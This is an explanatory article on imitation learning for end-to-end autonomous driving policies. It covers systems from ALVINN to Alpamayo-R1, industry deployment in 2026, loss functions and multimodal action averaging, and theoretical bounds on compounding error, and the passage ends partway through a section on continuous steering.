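# Imitation learning for end-to-end driving policies and the safety questions it raises

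## What end-to-end driving by imitation is

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network that turns a car's sensor data, mostly camera video, into a planned path or into steering and speed commands. Engineers usually train the network first by imitation. They record what a human driver, or a driving program in a simulator, did in each situation, and adjust the network until its output matches the recording. The idea dates from the late 1980s. As of late 2026, Tesla sells driver assistance built on an end-to-end network, the London company Wayve is preparing a similar product for three carmakers, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also trains its driving network end to end.

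The safety questions come from the method itself. Nobody writes down what the network should do when a child runs into the road, so there is no rule to inspect. A network can also match recorded driving closely but fail once its own steering determines where the car goes.

### Modular and end-to-end designs

Suppose a car is approaching a van parked on a city street, and a pedestrian steps out from behind it.

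A modular system divides driving among separate programs that run in sequence. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual order. Perception uses sensor data to detect objects, such as a pedestrian, and estimate their position and speed. Prediction forecasts where everyone will be over the next several seconds. Planning picks a path that keeps clear of them, and control turns that path into steering and braking. Any of these modules may contain a neural network, but the system is still modular because people designed the interfaces between the parts and can work on each part separately. After a near miss, they can check the data passed between modules to find out whether perception failed to detect the pedestrian or planning braked too late.

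Those interfaces also discard information. The cameras may have captured a pair of feet under the van a second before the pedestrian appeared, but if the perception system has no category for feet under a van, the planner receives no information about them.

An end-to-end policy takes in camera frames and outputs a braking path, and training adjusts everything in between at once to improve that output. The network forms its own intermediate quantities. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a network at the chip company NVIDIA only on images and steering angles, yet found that its early layers responded to the outline of an unpaved road. A network can likewise learn to respond to feet visible under a van if drivers in the recordings slowed for such things often enough. But no engineer chose that response, and no interface shows whether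 the network learned it.

"End-to-end" covers a range of designs. NVIDIA's 2016 network mapped pixels directly to a single steering value, while Tesla's current one also produces outputs that people can read. In the talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026), who heads the company's AI team, said that the driving output is just the next steering and acceleration, and that the network can also predict vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries, which engineers use for debugging. These extra outputs help, but a correctly detected pedestrian shows only that the network had the information, not that the braking command depended on it.

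Waymo's design is closer to the modular end. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, it has three main parts. A fast encoder combines camera images with lidar (laser distance measurements) and breaks the scene into objects, a slower vision-language model interprets the scene as a whole, and a decoder uses both results to choose what the car does. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, justified the fast encoder with an example almost identical to the van scene, in which an object appears from behind a parked car and milliseconds matter. The parts have separate jobs, but the training error passes back from the decoder through the other two, which is why Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov describes "end-to-end" as a training strategy and not an architecture. Engineers can still test the encoder alone by checking its list of objects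 against what was in the street.

### The basic terms

A *policy* is the function that maps what the car observes to what it does next, written a = π(o), where o is the observation, π the policy and a the action. The *expert* is the human or program whose driving engineers record and copy. A *demonstration* is a recorded stretch of that driving, in which sensor data is paired at each moment with the expert's action. *Behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a network on the demonstrations to predict the expert's action from the observation. Bojarski and colleagues did this by minimising the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the network's steering command and the target command for each image.

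Much of the safety argument depends on whether the policy's output affects what it observes next. In *open-loop* training or testing, the policy is shown a fixed recording. Even if its command in the van scene would have driven the car into the pedestrian, the next frame still comes from the recording, in which the human driver braked. In *closed-loop* training or testing, on a road or in a simulator, the policy's actions determine its next observations. One closed-loop run is called a *rollout*.

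*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters when it drives. Snow causes it for a policy trained only on dry-weather data. The policy's own driving can also cause it. If the policy passes the van half a metre closer than any recorded driver did, the cameras capture a view that no demonstration contains.

### ALVINN and NVIDIA's steering network

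The first well-known system of this kind was ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which steered a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a version with only 29 hidden units. Its inputs were a video image of 30 by 32 pixels, a coarser laser range image and one unit indicating whether the road had previously been lighter or darker than its surroundings. Each of the 45 output units represented a direction, from sharp left to sharp right, and the van followed the most active one. It drove at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny autumn weather. A conventional image-processing system had recently driven the same course at twice that speed.

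This first ALVINN trained on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes, each paired with the correct turn, rather than on a human's driving. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes ALVINN as learning from a human driver's recorded steering, which fits the later version Pomerleau presented in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. To train that version, a person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for about five minutes while the network learned from the live camera image and the person's steering. It could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, on dirt tracks, a bicycle path, a suburban street or a lined highway, with a separately trained network for each. Runs lasted up to half a mile, until the road ended or the van reached a difficult junction. A hand-programmed German system of the period reached 60 miles per hour on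 the autobahn, but only by relying on features such as painted lines that its programmers had picked for highways.

NVIDIA's 2016 network applied the same idea with far more data and computing power. An earlier project, DAVE, had driven a small radio-controlled car through a junk-filled alley and crashed about every 20 metres in complex surroundings. Bojarski and colleagues collected about 72 hours of human driving and trained a network with about 250,000 adjustable parameters on only the parts where the driver was staying in a lane. On the road, the network used the image from one front camera to produce one number, the inverse of the turning radius (1/r), which passes smoothly through zero when the car goes straight. It gave no speed or braking command. Like the human-trained ALVINN, it also learned from shifted camera views with corrected steering.

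On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. It also drove 10 miles on a multi-lane highway with no interventions. In their simulator, Bojarski and colleagues counted each intervention as six seconds of lost autonomy. By that rule, 98% autonomy still means a human takes over about once every five minutes. The test showed that a network can learn lane-keeping on real roads from images and steering alone, but it included no situation like the pedestrian behind the van.

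### Supervised assistance and driverless operation

The industry classifies driving automation using levels defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible. At Level 3 the driver may look away under set conditions. Mercedes-Benz sold a Level 3 system for motorways, and ClubAlfa's *Wayve conquista Mercedes* reports that Mercedes has left it out of the renewed S-Class. At Level 4 the car needs nobody at the wheel, but only within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed for. Carmakers also advertise "Level 2++", meaning assistance that works on city streets as well as motorways. Auto.cz's *Jedna AI má řídit Fiat, Maserati i Nissan* points out that SAE has no such level and that these systems are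 Level 2, so the driver remains responsible.

The same network can in principle run at either Level 2 or Level 4, but safety evidence for one level does not carry over to the other. With supervision, the safety record depends on both the policy and the driver. A policy that regularly makes dangerous mistakes can have a good record if drivers catch nearly all of them, and a better policy can have a worse record if drivers stop paying attention. The evidence therefore has to cover whether drivers notice errors and take over in time. Without a driver, only another mechanism in the car or a remote operator can catch a mistake, so the evidence has to cover the policy's own errors, including very rare ones, within the stated domain.

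The available evidence covers far less unsupervised driving than supervised driving, as Tesla's mileage shows. Elluswamy said that more than 10 billion miles had been driven with the company's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. According to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026), Tesla's robotaxis had covered nearly 2 million miles without driver supervision by the end of September 2026, or about one mile for every five thousand driven with FSD.

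### Who uses the approach in late 2026

Tesla has by far the most customers of the companies discussed here. *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (Teslarati, 2026) reports 1.74 million active FSD customers for the third quarter of 2026, and all the drivers among them must supervise the system. Tesla now sells it in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) attributes the change to German objections that the old name was misleading. Tesla's robotaxi service covers parts of six US metropolitan areas, mostly on low-speed routes, and still has a safety driver on board in the San Francisco Bay Area. Tesla aims to allow unsupervised driving in privately owned cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only where the robotaxi service already runs, according to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD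 to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026).

Wayve sells its software to carmakers. Musa (2026), in *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles*, reports that its agreement with Mercedes-Benz, for driver assistance in production cars within two years, is its third such deal in nine months. Stellantis plans its first product with Wayve for 2028, in North America, and Nissan intends to fit the system to a van in Japan by March 2028. Wayve (2026) also announced rides on Uber's London network from 3 September, with a supervising driver in the car. Waymo offers paid rides in about a dozen cities and uses hand-written rules and detailed maps alongside its trained network. The company told Reuters that "end-to-end models aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale," in a report that Claims Journal ran as *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like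 Humans* (2026). Nebot and Berrio Perez report that NVIDIA and the carmaker Rivian also plan supervised end-to-end driving.

It is unclear how much of this is imitation, because the companies have said more about what goes into their networks than about how they score the output in training. Elluswamy has said that Tesla trains on data from its customers' cars, and he mentioned reinforcement learning (training by reward) as a way to correct wrong actions. In a post that Teslarati reported, he wrote that "by training on human data" the system picks up human values. It is natural to infer from these remarks that Tesla starts with behaviour cloning, but he does not say so in them. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a standard recipe of behaviour cloning on fleet recordings followed by reinforcement learning on rare cases, but they write as outside academics.

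According to the public account, Wayve's system is one model that learns from real driving data. Wayve's published diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". Understanding AI's reporter found no details of how it works and guessed that it resembles Waymo's fast encoder. Waymo has published the layout of its system's three parts, but it was the reporter who explained that the decoder trains by predicting the actions in recorded examples.

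### The case for imitation

Supporters first argue that nobody has to write the driving rules by hand. Elluswamy gives the example of a large puddle on a road with a clear view ahead and an empty oncoming lane. A rule against entering the oncoming lane would wrongly stop the car from steering around the puddle, and an exception for puddles would need exceptions of its own. Driving requires many such small judgements, which people make without being able to state them, and recordings of their driving capture the results. Pomerleau made a practical case for imitation in 1989. Once he had a program to generate road images, half an hour of training produced a system about as good as one that had taken his colleagues many months to program.

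The argument is strong on performance but weak on assurance, because engineers can read a rule more easily than a learned policy. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, calls Wayve's system the "most advanced" but finds it difficult to see how it makes decisions, Claims Journal reports. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, rejects such worries, saying the company has tools to measure results and check what the system can do, according to Denar.mk's *„Mercedes-Benz“ се потпира на „Wayve“ за да ги стигне кинеските конкуренти*. Because his answer relies on testing instead of inspection, the assurance it offers depends on the quality of the tests.

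Imitation learning is also attractive because its training data is easy to collect. Every mile that a person drives in a car with cameras can yield labelled examples, because the person's steering and braking are the labels and nobody has to draw boxes around pedestrians. NVIDIA needed less than a hundred hours of driving for lane-keeping, and Tesla can draw on more than a million cars. Elluswamy claims that the first version shipped in China drove there with no Chinese training data, offering video clips as evidence. However, Nebot and Berrio Perez note that rare cases are sparse or absent in such recordings. For example, pedestrians stepping out from behind vans are much rarer than empty lanes.

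Finally, learning by imitation puts the public at less risk than learning by trial and error on real streets, where a system would have to hit things, or nearly hit them, to learn to avoid them. With imitation, a competent human drives while the data is collected, and the network takes control only once it can already do something sensible. But as Pomerleau pointed out in 1989, the network also needs examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake, and a good driver provides very few.

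## How recorded driving becomes a policy

To train a network on recorded driving, engineers first cut the recording into examples, each pairing an observation with the expert's action. They then decide what the network should predict, how to score its errors, and how to turn its predictions into movements of the steering wheel and pedals.

### Recording and filtering the data

Most driving is uneventful, so a network that trains on every frame equally will spend most of its training on empty straight roads. Much of the research uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator where researchers can stage the events they want. In *SimLingo*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it to record 3.1 million samples, about 215 hours of driving at four samples per second. They cut long routes into short ones, each centred on a single event. They also sorted the interesting samples into groups and drew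 from each group with a set probability, so one pass of training used only 650,000 samples.

Filtering can remove a large share of the data. For *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues recorded more than 400 hours of simulated driving and kept 100, using simple automatic rules to remove simulator failures, duplicates and edge cases. With recordings from real roads, developers also have to filter out bad driving, because the network will copy it. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper on an NVIDIA driving model, human annotators discard clips of illegal or unsafe driving before they label the rest. In *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, Chen, Wu and colleagues found little public information about how carmakers clean their fleet recordings.

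### Matching the inputs in time

Each example needs the camera images, the other sensor readings, the car's speed and the route, all from the same instant. Sensors record at different rates, so engineers match their readings by timestamp. If a lidar scan is even a tenth of a second older than the image, the scan places a car approaching at 20 metres per second two metres from its position in the image.

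A network that receives only one still image needs speed as a separate input, since the image does not show how fast the car is going. Codevilla and colleagues added it because the network otherwise could not learn when to accelerate or brake. Designers also choose how much of the past to include. Alpamayo-R1 receives two seconds of history, while *TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) used a single moment because earlier studies had found that a longer history may not improve driving.

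The recording also supplies the label, which is the path the expert drove after a given frame. A program reads the car's later positions from the log and expresses them relative to the car's position and heading at that frame.

### Encoding the scene

An encoder then compresses the images into a smaller set of numbers. Many recent encoders cut each image into patches and turn the patches into *tokens*, lists of numbers that describe the patches. The network then applies *attention*, which updates each token with a weighted mix of information from the others. The weights depend on the tokens' contents. Attention lets a distant traffic light affect how the network represents a car that is about to cross.

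The number of tokens limits how fast the policy can run. In Alpamayo-R1, an image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. A car with six to ten cameras would produce thousands of tokens per moment at normal resolution, too many for real-time driving. One of the model's optional encoders combines images from seven cameras into a fixed three-dimensional grid and represents them all in 288 tokens. But compression can lose small but important details. Renz and colleagues point out that a traffic light across a large junction may fill only a few pixels, so they split the camera image into two tiles and encode each at full resolution, using 512 tokens in total.

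### The training objective

Behaviour cloning then looks for the network settings that best reproduce the expert's actions. Codevilla and colleagues write the objective as

θ* = arg min_θ Σ_i ℓ(π(o_i, c_i; θ), a_i)

Here i numbers the examples, and Σ_i sums over all of them. In example i, o_i is the observation, c_i is a route command such as "turn right", and a_i is the expert's action. The policy π is the network, θ is all its adjustable numbers, and π(o_i, c_i; θ) is the action it outputs. The loss ℓ measures how far that action is from the expert's. "arg min" means the value of θ that makes the total loss smallest, and θ* is that value.

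In practice, training only approaches θ*. The computer takes a small batch of examples (120 in Codevilla and colleagues' experiments), calculates the loss, and shifts every number in θ slightly to reduce it. It repeats this many thousands of times.

The loss formula scores one recorded moment at a time, so it has no term for where the car ends up after acting. It also measures only the distance from what the expert did, so a path 30 centimetres too far towards an empty verge gets the same penalty as one 30 centimetres too far towards a cyclist.

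### Why junctions need a route command

At a crossroads, one recorded driver turns left, another goes straight and a third turns right. Their cameras may have captured nearly the same view, so a network that receives only the images has three conflicting labels for one input and no information about which one applies.

Conditional imitation learning solves this by making the route command c an input. The three drivers then provide three different examples, and at run time a navigation system supplies the command. On real recordings, adding the route as an input to a small version of Alpamayo-R1 trained to predict only paths reduced the average distance over six seconds between the human's path and the closest of six predicted paths from 0.97 to 0.83 metres.

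A command can be words or target points, which are map coordinates along the route. Renz and colleagues switched between the two at random during training, and their policy drove about equally well with either. Target points can cause problems when they are sparse. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) studied a policy that received only one at a time. If the point lay in the next lane, the car steered hard towards it and ignored the traffic in between, because a single point does not indicate when to change lanes. Giving the policy the previous, current and next points improved its driving in simulation, as did feeding the target point into the network earlier, where it could interact with the scene information.

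### Waypoints and controllers

NVIDIA's 2016 network predicted a single steering value. Many later research systems instead predict *waypoints*, positions the car should pass through over the next few seconds. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a general shift from direct control towards richer planned outputs.

Chen and colleagues give several reasons for the change from control commands to waypoints. Commands predicted separately at each step can make the car jerk, while waypoints cover a longer stretch of time. A network that outputs steering angles also adapts to the car it trained on, so it transfers poorly to a vehicle that steers or brakes differently. The case is not conclusive, since their survey found no clear performance gap between the two approaches, and Tesla's network still outputs steering and acceleration.

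A *controller* compares the waypoints with the car's current motion and sets the steering, throttle and brake. If successive waypoints are 0.25 seconds and 2.5 metres apart, the target speed is 10 metres per second, and a car travelling at 9 needs more throttle. TransFuser and SimLingo each use two PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers, one for steering and one for speed. A PID controller calculates its correction from the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing.

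Renz and colleagues found that waypoints spaced by time caused steering problems in turns and when the car swerved around obstacles. These waypoints also bunch up on one spot when the car waits at a red light, so they contain no information about the road ahead. SimLingo therefore predicts two sets of waypoints. One has a point every quarter of a second and determines speed, and the other has a point every metre and determines steering. In the researchers' comparison, this split raised the driving score by about 40%. The score is a simulator measure that combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions.

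The controller can matter as much as the network. When Renz and colleagues retrained an older policy on their own data, its driving score was 46. They raised the score to 63 by adjusting the controller to the new expert's speeds and accelerations. A test result therefore applies to a network and controller together, and may not hold if a carmaker changes the controller.

### When more than one action is right

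Suppose a box half a metre wide lies in the middle of a wide street. Half the recorded drivers pass it with the centre of their car 1.5 metres to the left of the box's centre, and half pass 1.5 metres to the right. Both choices are safe. Let y be the sideways position that the policy predicts, with left negative and right positive. The average squared error is

½(y − 1.5)² + ½(y + 1.5)² = y² + 2.25

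This error is smallest at y = 0, where the car drives straight into the box. It is 2.25 there, compared with 4.5 for copying either group of drivers exactly, so the collision has half the loss of a correct pass. An uneven split does not help much. If 60% of drivers go right, the best prediction is 0.3 metres to the right, which still hits the box. For a car 1.8 metres wide, nearly nine in ten drivers would have to choose the same side for the average path to clear the box.

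A route command does not resolve this, since both groups are following the same route. Machado and Antonelo (2026), in *Diffusion-2BC*, distinguish choices that a command can label from valid alternatives that have no label. They also note that a real network may learn one alternative instead of the average, which is safer here but still leaves out half of what the experts did.

Absolute error, the loss that TransFuser uses for its waypoints, is less harmful but does not solve the problem. With an even split, every position between the two groups has the same average error of 1.5 metres, so driving into the box scores no worse than going around it. With a 60–40 split, the error is lowest on the majority's side.

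The alternative is to have the network represent a probability distribution over actions instead of one best guess. Designers do this in several ways.

A path vocabulary is a fixed list of possible paths, and the network assigns a probability to each. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) identifies VADv2 as a planner of this type that learns its probabilities from many demonstrations. In the box example, the paths "left", "straight" and "right" would ideally get probabilities of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. This avoids the averaging because the network doesn't have to choose a single number between the two groups. However, the car can follow only the paths on the list.

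Diffusion models generate a path by gradually removing noise. During training, a program takes an expert action a_0 and mixes it with random noise ε:

a_t = √ᾱ_t · a_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The step number t indicates the noise level, and ᾱ_t (alpha-bar), which falls towards zero as t grows, sets the mix of action and noise. The network receives the noisy action a_t, t and the encoded scene, and learns to predict the noise ε. To drive, the system starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes the noise the network predicts. Different starting noise can lead to the left-hand path or the right-hand one. Training still uses squared error, but the network also receives the partly noisy action, which increasingly indicates one side as the noise decreases.

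Flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion, learns the direction from noise to action. If the noise is 0.3 and the expert's action is 1.5, the training target at 0.9, halfway along the straight line between them, is the difference, 1.2. Ten steps of 0.12 then lead from 0.3 to 1.5. According to *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving*, DiffusionDrive uses anchors to shorten the generation process, and GoalFlow uses a goal point to constrain the path.

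Token prediction is a method taken from language models. Engineers divide each continuous quantity, such as acceleration, into small ranges and assign each range a token. The network predicts the plan one token at a time, basing each token on the ones before it. If the early tokens represent steering left, the later ones can continue left, so the plan does not drift back towards the middle.

Machado and Antonelo compared ordinary regression with a diffusion policy in the CARLA driving simulator. Regression could not represent conflicting left and right turns at the same junction. The diffusion policy could take either turn, but it drove less consistently across several junctions without route commands. Adding a regression loss during training, applied to the image encoder that the regression and diffusion parts share, increased the average distance the policy covered. Diffusion is slower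 because each action takes many passes through part of the network instead of one.

A distribution over actions also doesn't determine which one to carry out. A probability of 0.5 for "left" reflects how often drivers went left, not how safe going left is. If a policy draws a new sample every fraction of a second, it might choose left and then right unless something keeps successive plans consistent.

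### TransFuser: combining cameras and lidar

TransFuser, a compact example of the whole pipeline, takes in images from three cameras, joined into one picture of 704 by 160 pixels, and a lidar scan of the area 32 metres ahead and 16 metres to each side. The scan is converted into an overhead grid with cells 12.5 centimetres wide, which records points above ground level separately from points on or below it. The same grid marks the next target point, and the network also receives the car's speed.

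Separate branches of the network process the image and the lidar grid. Attention exchanges information between them at several levels of detail, so the colour of a traffic light in the image can affect how the network represents a crossing car in the lidar data. The network then combines the branches' outputs into 512 numbers. A small recurrent network, which carries information from one output to the next, turns these into four waypoints, each expressed as an offset from the one before.

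The main loss is the absolute distance between the predicted and expert waypoints. Chitta and colleagues added four auxiliary losses, which train the network to estimate depth, label image regions such as road and pedestrians, draw a map of the road, and detect vehicles. The simulator provides these labels automatically. These tasks train the encoder to represent the scene, but the waypoint network does not take the map or vehicle boxes as input.

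TransFuser was trained on about 32 hours of driving, recorded as 228,000 frames at two per second. A rule-based expert with access to the simulator's true state did all the driving. Some of TransFuser's behaviour is not learned. If the car has not moved for 55 seconds, a hand-written rule makes it creep forward unless the lidar detects something just ahead. Nguyen and colleagues' current version, TransFuser v6, adds radar, replaces the recurrent network with attention, and trains on 73 hours of driving.

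### UniAD: perception and prediction inside the planner

UniAD, from 2023, puts the steps of a modular system inside one trainable network. It works from cameras alone, as *ALN-P3* (2025) notes. The first part converts the images into an overhead grid of features. According to *VLP* (2024), five modules then track objects, map the road, forecast motion, predict which areas will be occupied, and plan.

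The modules pass on *queries*, learned lists of numbers that gather information about things such as one tracked car. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) describes how these queries link the modules to a planner that predicts waypoints for the self-driving car. Unlike a hand-designed interface, a query can carry details that no engineer thought to name, such as the feet under the parked van.

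Each UniAD module trains on its own task, and joint training adjusts the earlier modules to improve the final plan. UniAD therefore needs labels for objects, maps and future motion as well as the expert's path. It gives engineers more to inspect than TransFuser does, because its planner uses information from the modules that produce the readable outputs. Engineers still cannot read everything a query contains.

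This extra structure has not guaranteed better driving. Renz and colleagues report that on a CARLA benchmark, the larger version of UniAD had a driving score of 46, while SimLingo, which has no such modules, scored 85. The two models learned from different simulated experts, so the gap can't be attributed to the design alone.

### SimLingo and Alpamayo-R1: driving with a language model

A vision-language-action model starts with a network already trained on images and text and adds driving as another output. SimLingo uses a model with about a billion parameters. Its inputs are a camera image, the car's speed written as text, and either a command or the next two target points. It first generates a sentence describing what the car should do and why, then predicts its two sets of waypoints in a single pass.

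The training loss combines cross-entropy for the text, which is lower when the network gives the correct next word a higher probability, with smooth-L1 loss for the waypoints, which squares small errors and grows in proportion to large ones. SimLingo can therefore generate varied text but predicts only one path for a given text. In the box example, if the loss switches from squared to proportional growth at one metre, the paths within half a metre of the box's centre on either side have the lowest error, and all of them hit the box. A generated sentence that specified "left" could determine the side before the network predicted the waypoints. In the researchers' tests, though, generating the commentary first did not improve driving by a statistically significant amount.

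Training on text also does not ensure that the words affect the path. If the instruction in an example only describes what the expert did, the network can often predict the path from the image alone. Renz and colleagues therefore simulated several possible futures for the same scene and paired each with a different instruction. The success rate for following instructions rose from under 30% to 73%.

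Alpamayo-R1 applies a similar idea to real roads. In the reported experiments, it uses a wide-angle and a telephoto front camera, the car's recent motion and, optionally, the route. It outputs a short explanation, then a plan of 64 steps at ten per second. Each step consists of an acceleration and a curvature, the same 1/r that NVIDIA's 2016 network predicted for a single moment. Simple equations of motion convert these values into positions. NVIDIA's researchers first tried predicting positions directly, but sensor noise in the recorded positions often made training worse.

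In training, each step of the plan becomes two tokens, 128 in all, so the language model can learn explanations and driving with the same next-token cross-entropy loss. On the road, a separate flow-matching decoder produces the plan in ten steps, which is much faster than generating 128 tokens. The decoder has its own loss, which measures the difference between the predicted and correct direction from noise to the expert's action. The whole system responds in 99 milliseconds.

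NVIDIA trained and tested its Alpamayo-R1 model on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries, about 2,500 times as much as the original TransFuser had. A smaller set of 700,000 video segments also has written explanations, most produced by other AI models. During imitation training, the model learns to match the written explanations and the expert's plans, but the loss does not directly check that the model's own explanation and plan agree. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that the model can therefore give a reason that contradicts its planned path, or cite a cause that is not in the scene. NVIDIA added reinforcement learning to reduce both errors.

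## Why small errors can grow when the policy drives

Suppose a car driven by a learned policy drifts 20 centimetres to the left of its lane's centre. The human drivers it learned from were rarely that far over, so the training data contains few camera views from that position, and the network steers slightly worse than usual. The car drifts further left, where there is even less training data. If the offset grows by 20% every second, a car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane, which has 85 centimetres to spare on each side, crosses the line after about eight seconds, even though each steering error was small.

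Small errors grow over a drive because each one moves the car towards less familiar situations, a problem known as compounding error. The training loss doesn't measure this growth because it scores recorded moments one at a time. Researchers have proved that the combined effect of the errors can grow in proportion to the length of the drive, with its square, or exponentially, depending on what they assume about the actions, the expert and the car.

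### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of imitation errors can grow with the square of the horizon. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

T is the horizon, the number of decisions in the drive. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1. In the example below, the cost is 1 if the car is off course and 0 otherwise. J(π) is the expected total cost when the policy π drives, and J(π*) is the same total for the expert. The error rate ε is the average chance per step that the policy picks a different action from the expert in situations the expert meets, so engineers can estimate it from recordings they kept out of training.

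To prove the bound, suppose the expert and the policy start from the same place and meet the same chance events. As long as they pick the same actions, the two drives are identical, so they must first disagree in a situation the expert also reached. In such situations the chance of a disagreement averages ε per step, so the chance of at least one in T steps is at most Tε. After a disagreement, the recordings guarantee nothing about what the policy will do. At worst, its cost is one unit higher than the expert's on every step, or T in total. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε times T, or T²ε.

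A policy that makes ten decisions a second for one minute makes T = 600 decisions. If ε = 0.001, it would match the expert 99.9% of the time on held-out recordings. How much of that minute it spends off course depends on what follows an error.

| When the car is back on course after an error | Steps off course out of 600, on average |
|---|---|
| At the next step | 0.6 |
| After 20 steps (2 seconds) | about 12 |
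| Never | about 149 |
| Worst case under the bound | 360 |

The figure of 149 is the sum, over all 600 steps, of 1 − 0.999^t, the chance that an error has happened by step t. It is well below 360 because the proof uses two overestimates. Only 45% of these drives contain an error, but the proof uses 60% because adding up the chances of an error at each step counts a drive with two errors twice. The proof also counts all 600 steps after an error, when about 330 remain on average.

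Some policies do reach 360. Suppose a policy goes wrong at the first step in 60% of drives and never again disagrees with the expert on the expert's route. Its error rate, averaged over 600 steps, is still 0.001, but 60% of its drives are off course from start to finish, which averages 360 off-course steps per drive. Ross and colleagues cite an example that reaches the bound, so no proof can lower the bound without further assumptions.

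### Recoverability

The same error rate of 0.001 can thus mean half a step off course or more than half the drive. Ross and colleagues capture the difference with a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. A task is recoverable if u stays small however long the drive is. They prove that

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε′

where ε′ is the policy's error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches. To see why, let the policy drive the first part of the route and the expert the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes a single action, which adds at most u times the chance that this action is wrong. After T such moves the policy drives the whole way. With u = 20 and ε′ = 0.001, the bound is 12 steps. If one mistake can ruin the whole drive, u is as large as T and the quadratic bound returns.

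The expert must be able to recover from the error, which keeps u small, and the policy must act correctly in the situations its own errors lead to, which keeps ε′ small. Any competent driver can bring a car back from 20 centimetres off centre, but this doesn't help a network whose training data contains few such corrections. The recordings can't be used to estimate ε′ because they show only situations the expert encountered.

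Ross and colleagues demonstrated the problem in two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person drove laps of a track floating in space, and a simple controller learned from those laps to steer using a shrunken game image. Each lap supplied about 1,000 examples. Adding more laps did not reduce how often the controller fell off the track, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of recovering from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The controller trained to copy it often got stuck against obstacles, since no demonstration showed how to get away. Their remedy, DAgger, has the expert label the situations the controller reaches with the correct action.

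### How log loss can avoid the quadratic penalty

These results suggested that the error of a policy trained only on recordings must grow with the square of the number of steps it drives. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that this growth can be avoided if three conditions hold.

One requirement is that training minimises the log loss, the cross-entropy that NVIDIA used for Alpamayo-R1's driving tokens. It equals log(1/p), where p is the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action. Added up over a drive, the log loss measures how probable the policy makes the whole recorded sequence of actions, so minimising it fits the policy to complete drives.

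The second condition is realizability, which means that the network can represent the expert's policy. The last is parameter sharing, which means that the same network makes the decision at every step, as is normal in driving. Without parameter sharing, training in effect has to fit a separate policy for each step, and the quadratic growth comes back.

For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues obtain the following bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

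J(π) − J(π*) ≤ 8T · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded drives, each T steps long, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The bound grows with T instead of T².

The gain comes from changing one step of the earlier proof. Ross and Bagnell multiply a per-step error rate by T to limit the chance of a disagreement anywhere in the drive. Foster and colleagues limit that chance directly, and their limit does not rise with T. If the chance is 1%, a 600-step drive has at most 6 extra steps off course on average. A 1,200-step drive, learned from the same number of full-length recordings, has at most 12, whereas quadratic growth would raise the limit to 24.

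Foster and colleagues also tested a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using experts trained with reinforcement learning. After they scaled the rewards to make episodes of different lengths comparable, the performance gap between the imitating policy and the expert did not grow as episodes got longer.

Human driving fits at least two of these assumptions poorly. Different drivers may act differently in the same situation, and so may one driver on different occasions, as with the drivers who passed a box in the road on either side. Foster and colleagues prove that when the expert is random in this way, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² in the worst case, even if the learner can query the expert during training. Realizability is also doubtful. A driver may brake because of something she noticed in the mirror ten seconds ago, and no function of the last two seconds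 of front-camera video can reproduce that decision. The researchers acknowledge that their results may not account for an expert whom the network cannot represent.

### Why continuous steering is harder

The analyses so far count every action that differs from the expert's as an error. That makes sense for a choice between "left" and "right", but a steering angle is continuous, so even an output that is 0.01 degrees off counts as an error. ε is then close to 1 at every step, which makes T²ε larger than T and the bound useless.

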